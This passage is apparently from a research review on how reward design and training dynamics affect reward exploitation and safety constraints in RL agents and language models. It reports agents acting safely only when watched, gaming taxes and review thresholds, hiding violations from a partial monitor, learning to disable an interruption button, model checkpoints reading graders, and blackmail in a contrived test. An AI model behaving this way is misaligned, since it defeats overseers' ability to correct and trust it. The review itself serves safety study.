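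The larger model had therefore found the safe path and was learning to use it only when watched, which is the best policy for the observed reward. Budget limits ended its training before it converged. More exploration would probably have brought it closer to 44 and 29, leaving the gap at 15. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap narrows at 14 billion parameters, but by their approximate figures it is 15 at both sizes. The failure is structural in the sense that the reward favours it, and lock-in does not explain it.

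Boat Race is a better candidate for lock-in. Without any training on the grids, the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24 in observed reward, slightly more than the 22 that the trained models earned from their loop. The observed reward barely distinguishes the two strategies, so an agent is likely to settle on whichever it finds first. Training a model that already completes laps would test this directly. If it kept completing them, its starting policy would be the reason.

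Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways of breaking the pattern:

- **Finer credit assignment.** GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, also compares individual actions taken from the same position. It made no difference in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation.
- **Exploration prompts.** Asking the model to consider unvisited areas delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help either.
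- **Entropy bonuses.** A weight of 0.01 left the exploits in place. A weight of 0.1 produced incoherent text and large negative rewards.

The two entropy weights differ by a factor of ten, so a useful value might lie between them. But there is reason to expect little from this kind of randomness. If the detour requires six moves in a row that the model makes only 10% of the time each, the model completes it once in a million episodes. An entropy bonus that doubles each probability raises the rate 64-fold, but only to about once in 16,000 episodes. Çağatan and Zhao similarly argue that a bonus on individual tokens produces local variation, whereas finding the safe path requires the agent to commit to an alternative for many steps.

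The experiments provide little evidence about other stabilisers, because every run used a KL weight of 0.01. A heavier penalty might not have helped. If the reference was the untrained model, as is usual, the penalty would have pulled the agents back towards wandering. A fairer test would start from a model that already takes the detour and then vary the KL weight.

### Agents that learn to work before they pay tax

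*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) provides a second case of staged training, this time with explicit thresholds. In its simulated economy, agents trained with PPO gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses over episodes of ten tax years. A second learning system, the planner, sets the tax rate in each of seven income brackets and is trained to improve a measure of social welfare. Each rate applies only to the income within its bracket, so crossing a boundary can change the rate on additional income but doesn't trigger a lump-sum penalty.

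High-earning agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which lowered their total tax. Alternating saves tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one that earns 200 and then nothing pays 60. With the two rates reversed, the steady earner pays 20 and the alternating earner pays 60.

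Zheng and colleagues did not observe this tax gaming under a schedule modelled on the US federal one, in which rates rise with income. The agents under that schedule had the same algorithm and the same kind of tax-free early training. This is good evidence that the gaming came from the tax rates and not from how the agents were trained.

Training had to be staged because the agents and the planner kept changing each other's rewards. In the first phase there were no taxes, and the cost of labour rose gradually. Many actions require labour but few bring in income, so agents that faced the full labour cost from the beginning could settle on doing nothing. This phase lasted 50 million steps according to the paper's text, but 25 million according to its list of settings.

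Taxes began in the second phase, with a cap on the highest rate. In the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, the cap rose from 10% to 100% over the first 54 million samples. Without the cap, a planner that was still choosing rates at random could take nearly all of an agent's income and make even good behaviour look worthless.

The planner also began with a strong entropy bonus, which the researchers then reduced. Its early tax rates were therefore highly random, and the agents learned to adjust to whatever rates they saw. Similarly, an agent trained with many different review thresholds may learn to follow whatever rule is in force, or to stop just short of the current threshold to avoid review.

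The staging helped the agents learn to work and respond to taxes. They still learned to avoid tax where the schedule rewarded it, but only in ways the simulation allowed. They could not hide income, for example. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the welfare results depend on agents having no responses outside the modelled actions.

### Should a penalty come first or later?

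The AI Economist's reason for delaying costs also applies to fines. Suppose an attempt at a task earns 1, doing nothing earns 0 and crossing a limit brings an expected fine of 5. A new agent that accidentally crosses the limit on 30% of attempts earns −0.5 per attempt on average, so training teaches it to do nothing. An agent that has practised until it crosses on only 5% of attempts averages 0.75, so it has a reason to keep attempting the task.

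Delay is riskier when crossing is profitable. Suppose that crossing earns 1 and a safe approach earns 0.8 until a fine reduces the reward for crossing to 0. By then the agent may have almost stopped using the safe approach. The formula above, now with $\Delta = 0.8$ in favour of safety, gives the time until half of its attempts are safe:

| Share of safe attempts when the fine begins | Updates needed |
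|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 68 |
| 0.1% | 630 |

In practice, the last case could take longer or never happen, because small batches would rarely contain a safe attempt. The agent may instead learn from the fine to do nothing or to avoid detection, if either is more common than the safe approach at that point.

The best time to introduce a penalty is therefore after the agent can do the task and before safe behaviour has become rare. A warm start, in which a developer fine-tunes the agent on examples of competent work within the limit, can make this easier. The agent can learn the task without first practising violations, and the penalty can apply from the first update.

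### Traits a model inherits from fine-tuning

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how much of a production model's safety-related behaviour comes from the stages before reinforcement learning. They applied supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared the results with the production models.

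The two groups scored similarly on alignment dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. They also cheated at similar rates when asked to speed up an algorithm measured by a timing script. The later stages, including reinforcement learning, seem to have changed little on these tests. Google DeepMind cautions that the finding may not hold for other model families or for future versions of Gemini.

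A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), investigated where three unwanted traits in language models came from: blackmailing in a contrived test, doubting that the year was 2026, and expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told they were wrong. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model blackmailed and doubted the date. With Olmo's original training answers, it largely did neither. Negative emotion depended less on the source of the answers.

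The suspicious examples were role-play prompts, about 5% of the total. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. A developer who wants a safer starting policy may therefore need to add examples of better behaviour, since deleting bad ones can leave the trait in place.

These results also make it harder to attribute an agent's traits to fine-tuning alone. The model that writes the training answers may have acquired habits from the reward in its own reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning can pass those habits on to the agent's starting policy.

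Other ways of shaping the starting policy have had less lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that how training texts portray AI affects a model's behavior, and that this effect weakens but persists through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a version of this idea on a model the size of o4-mini. Before reasoning training, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third received no such training.

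The expected differences remained on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but disappeared, on average, in tests where the model acted as an agent. Some of those tests used impossible coding problems to elicit cheating. OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. The documents told stories about fictional AIs, whereas Gemini's fine-tuning data directly demonstrated how to answer. That may be why the effects of Gemini's fine-tuning lasted and those of the documents did not, but the two studies also used different models, training and tests.

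### Does the order of training stages matter?

Geodesic Research argues that developers should align a model before a long reinforcement learning stage, because misalignment that develops during that stage may be hard to remove later. The arithmetic above supports part of this argument. Making an exploit rarer before training delays it roughly in proportion, and once the exploit dominates, few honest attempts remain for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

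Supervised fine-tuning avoids that second problem because its examples come from outside the model, so a later round can demonstrate honest behaviour that the model no longer produces. However, the correction may apply only to the kinds of task in the examples. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that showed this pattern with tasks labelled by year. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed the underperformance on those tasks but had no effect on 2027 tasks.

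## What happens when the penalty is adjusted during training?

A developer who fixes a penalty in advance has to guess how large it should be, and a good guess early in training may be wrong once the agent has improved. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the developer instead states how much harm is tolerable, and the algorithm looks for the penalty. The environment reports a *cost* separately from the reward, such as 1 for every step a robot spends in a dangerous area. The agent then has to solve

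$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_C$ is the expected total cost of an episode and $d$ is the limit. Most algorithms handle the limit by charging a price $\lambda$, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, for each unit of cost. The agent maximises $J - \lambda J_C$, and the algorithm regularly updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

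The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it doesn't. PPO and TRPO with this addition are called PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. The step size $\eta$ is part of the training dynamics, because it doesn't affect which policies satisfy the limit or which of those earns the most reward.

### The limit as a budget

For example, suppose an agent chooses how much cost $c$ to incur per episode and receives a reward of $6c - c^2/20$. Without a penalty, it chooses 60, where the reward peaks. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, it stops where one more unit would add exactly $\lambda$ to the reward, which gives $c = 60 - 10\lambda$. If the cost limit is 25, the multiplier $\lambda$ should settle at 3.5.

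This agent can't settle below the limit. At a cost of 20, the multiplier would keep falling and the agent would keep taking on more cost. If the developer lowers the limit to 10, the cost settles at 10, because the agent takes on as much cost as the limit allows. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, uses the multiplier to show where the agent is relative to the limit. A multiplier of zero means the agent is safely inside the limit, a finite positive value means it is on the boundary, and a multiplier that grows without end means no safe option exists.

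Using the whole budget is harmless if the designers are indifferent to costs below 25. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing costs further brings no useful gain in safety. But if the designers wanted no harm at all and chose 25 because zero looked unattainable, an agent that uses the whole budget is exploiting the limit, much as it would by clustering its actions at a fixed review threshold.

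An adjustable penalty has an advantage over a fixed one when the agent gets better at its task. If the agent learns to earn twice as much reward at the same cost, its cost would rise from 25 to 42.5 with the multiplier fixed at 3.5. An adjustable multiplier would rise to 7 and bring the cost back to 25.

### One objective, three step sizes

The multiplier has to find its resting value, and the step size determines how it gets there. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ and a cost of 60, and assuming that the agent adapts fully to each new price, the costs after each update are:

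| Step size η | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 25.5 |
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 33.8 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 23.9 | 25.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 53.8 |

Each update multiplies the distance from the limit by $1 - 10\eta$. With a step of 0.05, the distance halves each time, so the agent approaches the limit from above and exceeds it at every update. With a step of 0.15, the distance halves and changes sign, so the agent exceeds the limit at every second update. With a step of 0.25, the swings would grow forever if the cost could go below zero. Because it can't, they continue without settling.

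All three rows have the same reward, cost and limit. Yet a developer who stopped the third run after five updates would have an agent that causes no harm, while stopping one update later would leave the agent at more than twice the limit.

Real agents don't adapt fully each time the multiplier changes, which makes overshooting more likely. Suppose the agent moves only a fifth of the way towards its new best cost at each update. With the step of 0.05, the multiplier then climbs to 6.2, because it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit of 25. The cost drops to about 13, and after 16 updates it is back above the limit.

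Common software settings resemble the first row of the table. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for one code library, sets a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step of 0.035, so the agent begins with almost no penalty. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, from a similar library, warns that a large starting multiplier or step can lead to low reward, while smaller values may lead the agent to violate the limit.

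Some methods also cap the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the multiplier after training, while the agent is in use, and caps it at the largest tested value at which the agent keeps more than 75% of the return it earns with no penalty. A cap protects performance, but the agent may exceed the cost limit. In the example, a cap of 2 would leave the cost at 40 however long training ran.

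### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep the agent within the limit throughout training. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current one (TRPO's trust region) and whose estimated cost is within $d$. CPO recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind changes in the cost. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost.

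TRPO's bound on the return has a counterpart for costs. Achiam and colleagues prove that after each exact update

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\epsilon_C$ the largest expected change in future cost, in any situation, from switching to the new policy's action. This is the clearest case in the literature of a stabiliser that comes with a guarantee about an explicit limit. Unfortunately, the guarantee is very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would take a trust region about 20,000 times smaller.

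The experiments went better than the bound suggests. Simulated robots had to run in circles while staying inside a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. In the simpler tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit, which is also direct evidence that agents use all the cost they are allowed. A learned multiplier with the same kind of trust region usually satisfied the limit eventually, but repeatedly over- and under-corrected before that.

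In one of those failures, a four-legged robot with a learned multiplier stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The penalty needed to restrain it then rose faster than the multiplier did, and its constraint violations spiked. It had stayed near the limit earlier because it lacked skill. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot safe but could greatly reduce its return.

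Fixed penalties did poorly too. For the four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to very large costs, and a weight of 5 produced an agent that never learned to earn any reward.

### The Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, a larger comparison reversed the ranking. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on its 18 constrained environments. Each unsafe step cost 1, episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was 25. The table gives each result as a percentage of the figure for PPO with no constraint:

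| | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had the same rewards, costs and limit, and both use a trust region. They differ mainly in how they set the multiplier, yet CPO ended with 59% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost and TRPO-Lagrangian with about 2%. This is some of the strongest evidence that the optimizer affects how well agents keep to an explicit limit on their behaviour. It is also a reason not to assume that the algorithm with the stronger theoretical guarantee will be safer in practice.

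Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and infer that these environments are harder than those in the 2017 study. They also left out a learned hazard predictor that the original CPO used to make its cost estimates more cautious. This probably isn't the main reason for the failure, because CPO nearly satisfied its limits in 2017 even without the predictor. The comparison used three random seeds and hand-tuned settings, and the researchers caution that better tuning could improve any of the algorithms.

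The Lagrangian methods had low costs partly because their agents performed the task poorly. On the hardest robot, a four-legged one called Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned no return and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of PPO's. Without a constraint, the same robot learned to walk well. An agent that barely moves rarely hits anything, so a cost within the limit is informative only if the return is also reasonable.

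### Damping the multiplier

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call *integral* control, and it acts late. When the cost drops to the limit, the multiplier is at its peak, so the cost keeps falling, and the same delay lets it climb too far on the way back.

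Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The developer chooses the three weights, the $K$s. The proportional term responds immediately and shrinks as the violation shrinks, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

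In the slow-adapting example above, adding a proportional weight of 0.1 to the step of 0.05 prevents most of the swing. The cost falls to 22 instead of 13, then returns to 25, exceeding it by at most about 0.1. The resting point is the same as before because both extra terms are zero once the cost is steady at the limit.

Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation in most Safety Gym environments with the ordinary penalty update. Adding proportional control damped nearly all of it across a wide range of integral weights, while returns stayed high. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. This slower approach would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

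In one of their results, unlike in the simple example, a faster integral step made the robots' oscillations smaller and eventually eliminated them. But it also made the multiplier jump between extremes, which appears to have lowered the return. A developer could therefore get steady costs from an unstable multiplier, and would need to track both.

The scale of the reward also matters. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the required penalty multiplier ten times larger, so a controller with the same settings is effectively ten times weaker. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Training then looked almost the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

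### Is a steadier multiplier safer?

Later tests of PID control disagree. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25. They measured the share of time steps in violation after the agent first reached the limit:

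| Task | Ordinary update | Proportional-integral update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The proportional-integral multiplier was visibly steadier in training, but it clearly reduced violations in only two of the four tasks. In the Goal task, the agent's cost stayed above the limit throughout training. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of weights, with no derivative term, so better tuning might have helped. They conclude that PID control moves the tuning problem elsewhere instead of solving it.

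They also compared the ordinary update with a multiplier fixed at the best value they could find for each task. In theory, both lead to the same policy. They ended with the same performance in Circle and Goal, but the adjusted multiplier earned a higher return in Button and Push. The agent with the adjusted multiplier first pursued reward with little restraint, then came back within the limit. The agent with the fixed multiplier improved more gradually and behaved more cautiously throughout. If the early violations happen in a simulator, adjusting the multiplier may well be better.

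Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, propose a more elaborate controller, ADRC (active disturbance rejection control). It estimates how much of the change in cost comes from noise and from the policy's own learning, and corrects for it. It also starts with a limit near the agent's current cost and tightens it smoothly towards $d$. In a task where a simulated racing car drives to goals, the share of training in violation was:

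| Algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |

TD3 and DDPG, which reuse stored experience, gained little from either controller here. They gained more in a second task, where ADRC cut TD3's violations from 81% to 41%. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of over 20 percentage points for PPO in the racing-car task.

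Zhang and colleagues describe ADRC as robust to its settings because every setting they tried did better than PID. But in one test with PPO, changing a single weight from 1 to 0.01 cut violations from 70% to 20%. With the reward and the limit unchanged, the controller's setting thus mattered more than the choice between ordinary and PID updates.

There is strong evidence that multiplier dynamics affect violations, but weaker evidence for any particular controller. Damping helps in most published comparisons, but not in all tasks or with all algorithms. Researchers are still adding stabilisers to existing methods. For example, *SGPC* (2026) adds a constraint on the policy to Lagrangian methods that reuse stored experience, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO. The experiments described here use simulated robots, so they are only indirect evidence about language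 models.

### Safe during training, on average or every time?

An agent can break the limit for most of training and still end up within it. In Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian's final excess cost was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, but its cost per step over the whole of training was 24.5% of unconstrained PPO's. The final figure matters if training happens in a simulator and the developer deploys only the final policy, while the figure for the whole of training matters if the agent learns on real roads or with real customers. Spoor and colleagues suggest that Lagrangian methods suit training in a simulator, since they approach a limit over time and do not enforce it at every step.

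Averaging over training can hide instability. The six costs in the diverging example average 24.4, which is within the limit, though three of them exceed it. The run that settles smoothly from above averages higher, at 30.7. Ray and colleagues recommend the average cost over training as a measure, but acknowledge that a steady run and a wildly oscillating one can have the same average.

The limit usually applies to the average cost over episodes, so it allows rare but severe violations. An agent with no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth exactly meets an average limit of 25. If the agent can tell which episodes offer the most reward for breaking the rules, an average limit favours concentrating violations in those episodes.

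*Saute RL* instead aims to keep every episode within its limit, by letting the agent see how much of its budget is left. In a task where a simulated car drives to goals, the costs per episode during training were:

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
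| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID had a lower mean cost than TRPO-Lagrangian but a higher 99th percentile, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have missed its worst episodes. Sauté nearly eliminated the costs, and its task score was within the normal variation of the other methods. It achieved this large reduction by changing the constraint and what the agent observes, while changing the multiplier controller left costs in the worst episodes roughly the same.

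Finished policies can also differ in how often they break a limit. On a swimming robot, Zhang and colleagues found that PPO with PID had a violation rate of 28% at the end of training, compared with 14% for PPO with ADRC. This was partly because the ADRC agent settled at a lower average cost (16.8 instead of 22.4), which left more margin.

### When the monitor misses some of the cost

The multiplier responds to measured cost, so an adjustable penalty can make the effect of a blind spot worse. In the earlier example, the agent had a cost limit of 25. If the monitor records only half of the cost, either because it is weak or because the agent has learned which violations it misses, the agent can incur a true cost of 50 and still appear to be exactly at the limit. The multiplier falls from 3.5 to 2 because the agent appears to need less restraint. With the penalty fixed at 3.5, the true cost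 would still have risen, but only to 42.5.

If the monitor records less than about 42% of the cost, even the unrestrained agent appears to be within the limit. The multiplier then drops to zero, leaving the agent no reason to avoid even the violations the monitor catches. A falling multiplier is therefore as ambiguous as a falling catch rate, since better evasion can cause either.

A second measure of harm could help if it catches harms that the recorded cost misses. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adjusts the multiplier using both the recorded cost and a score from a model that interprets images. The standard version of Safety Gym can't test for missed harms, because the simulator reports every unsafe interaction that counts towards the limit.

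## Should safe behaviour be credited to the objective or to the training dynamics?

An agent may stay on the permitted side of an oversight boundary because its reward favours doing so, or because training did not reach the policy that the reward favours. The two cases can look identical in a log, but the agents behave differently when a developer changes the training recipe. An early result on interrupting agents shows that changing the learning rule alone can produce this difference.

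### Q-learning, Sarsa and the red button

People sometimes need to interrupt a learning agent, for example by pressing a red button that overrides its controls. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to disable the button. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes how Orseau and Armstrong (2016) addressed this problem. Roughly, an agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't teach it to prevent or seek further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning already has this property. Sarsa, another learning rule, needs a simple modification to have it.

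Suppose a robot can sort parcels at its desk for a reward of 6 or carry them down a corridor for 10. On half of the corridor trips, a person overrides the robot and turns it round, so it earns nothing. The robot can prevent this by pressing a button first, which lowers its reward by 1. The learning rules arrive at these values:

| | Sorting | Corridor | Corridor after pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
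| Sarsa | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Q-learning | 6 | 10 | 9 |

Sarsa learns from the action that actually followed, including an override, so its estimate averages finished and interrupted trips, and it learns to press the button. Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, which is to continue down the corridor, so the overrides don't lower its estimate and it doesn't press the button. The modified Sarsa uses the action the robot would have chosen without the override, and its estimate is also 10.

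The Q-learning robot earns 5 per trip on average when it could earn 9. More training doesn't change this, because its estimate converges to 10. A trust region, by contrast, only changes how long an agent takes to reach the same policy.

The result depends on how the interruption works. If the corridor has a trap that stops the robot half the time, carrying on is worth 5 on average, so Q-learning learns to press the button too. The robot must also finish some trips, because if a person overrode every one, it would never learn that finishing earns 10.

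Leike and colleagues note that policy gradient methods resemble Sarsa here and are not safely interruptible without modification, so the theorem does not directly show that agents trained with PPO or GRPO are safe to interrupt. Leike and colleagues also mention a proposal to let an interrupted episode continue in simulation. In the robot example, the agent would then collect the reward of 10 even when a person stops it, so Sarsa would have no reason to press the button either. A developer can therefore get the same behaviour by changing either the learning rule or the rewards the agent experiences.

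### What A2C and Rainbow did in the gridworlds

The off-switch environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* uses a kind of interruption that affects what Q-learning learns. To reach the goal, the agent must cross a square that has a 50% chance of trapping it until the episode ends. It can disable the trap by taking a longer route that crosses a button. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

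If the direct route took 8 steps and the button added 4, the direct route would earn 42 when the agent wasn't interrupted and −100 when it was, for an average of −29. The button route would always earn 38, so the observed reward favours it by 67 points. The hidden reward counts only uninterrupted episodes, where the direct route is better by 42 to 38, so the designers mildly prefer that the agent leave the button alone.

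Leike and colleagues tested A2C, a policy gradient method, and Rainbow, which extends deep Q-learning. With some tuning, both learned to earn the observed reward quite well. Both did poorly on the hidden reward in the environments where the two rewards differ, which include the off-switch, the absent supervisor and a puzzle in which the shorter route leaves a box permanently stuck in a corner. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling such problems. Two very different learning rules failed in the same way, which points to the objective as the cause.

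In the suite's other environments, the observed and hidden rewards are identical, but the agents struggled to reach the maximum return. Their failure must come from the training, including the range of situations they trained in, rather than from a mistaken reward, because the safest policy also earns the most.

### Three views of what reward does

One view is that only the reward's optimum matters in the long run, because better optimizers will reach it. Much of the evidence on stabilisers supports this, since trust regions and small KL penalties mostly delay exploitation. An agent that is safe only because its optimizer is weak also becomes less safe each time the optimizer improves. A developer who holds this view would put most of their effort into repairing the reward.

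The best reply is that several policies are often optimal. Two policies that act the same way in every training situation earn the same reward, even if they would act differently elsewhere, so a stronger optimizer can't select between them by reward. The behaviour of even a perfectly trained agent can therefore depend on both the objective and the learning rule, as it does for the robot in the corridor.

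Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and need not become something the agent wants. On this view, an agent that never tries an exploit never learns it, even if the exploit would earn the most reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a related argument that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward is applied to. The lock-in that Çağatan and Zhao proposed for their gridworld agents would be an example.

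This argument weakens as training runs grow and models become more capable. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, a run of 10 million attempts will almost certainly include it, although a single success may not be enough to make the exploit common. Capable models also don't search at random. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples on some tests. An exploit that a weak agent would almost never find by chance can be obvious to an agent that has read the grading script.

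The *behavioral selection model* combines the two views. Training selects behaviours according to the reward they earn, but the outcome also depends on how likely each behaviour was at the start, much as a Bayesian posterior depends on both the prior and the evidence. This fits the earlier arithmetic on starting policies, in which an exploit that earns more reward usually takes over eventually, but takes longer to do so the rarer it is at first.

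Researchers can use this model to explain any result afterwards, by attributing reward exploitation to strong selection and its absence to a strong prior. To make a prediction, they have to measure the strength of both selection and the prior before training ends.

### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make this kind of prediction. They trained agents with PPO to find objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal object, and 96 more trained first on one goal and then on another, for 3 million steps each time.

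The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Most pairs were unlike anything in training, but the agents' choices were still fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores correctly predicted its preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

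Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second, even one that lacked those features. When the goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed *latent policy gradients*, which simulates training with ten numbers in place of the agent's 4.8 million weights. Each number roughly represents the value of one feature, and an object's value is the sum over its features. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on a goal updates the values by

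$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_{\text{old}}}{2}\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is 1 for the goal's two features and 0 for all others, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the goal's value before the update, and $1/\tau$ is the value at which training has no further effect. In the full model, the update can also be larger for some features than for others.

With $1/\tau = 4$ and all values starting at zero, training on a red cross and then a red ring gives:

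| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After the red ring as well | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Same two goals in reverse order | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The red ring already has a value of 2 when its training begins, because it is red. Red and ring share the remaining 2 equally. If the agent then has to choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, the model predicts that it will go to the cross in about 73% of the mazes where it reaches either, although it trained on the ring most recently. An agent trained on the same two rewards in the reverse order, for the same time and with the same algorithm, favours the ring by the same margin.

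The method used 57 shared constants to fit the data well across 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, which is evidence that training history matters. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences between agents.

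The study gives strong evidence that, at least in this setting, reward in training doesn't determine behaviour outside it. Its evidence about stabilisers is indirect, because every agent used PPO and no maze contained a reviewer or a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Each agent also had only one random seed, though the large number of similar pipelines partly makes up for this.

A feature of the first goal kept its value when the later reward did not depend on it. This does not show that safe behaviour taught first would persist if it lowered the reward in the second stage, because training would then push against it. In the mathematical model, the old goal would also lose value if it were placed in the second maze as a useless distraction.

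### Measuring what training selects

Biologists have a formula for how selection changes the average level of a trait in a population, called the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. Let $z$ be the level of a trait in an attempt and $w$ the weight that training gives to the attempt. The average trait then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

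The first term, selection, increases the trait if attempts that show it earn more reward. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait that don't come from reweighting the attempts.

Suppose 20 of 100 attempts stop just below a review threshold. All 20 succeed and earn a reward of 1, as do 60 of the other 80. If training weights each attempt by its reward, the share that stops short rises from 20% to 20/80, or 25%, even if stopping short did nothing to cause the successes. Geneticists call this *hitchhiking*: a trait spreads because it occurs alongside something else that helps.

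For a trait that an attempt either shows or doesn't, the selection term equals

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,g}{\bar w}$$

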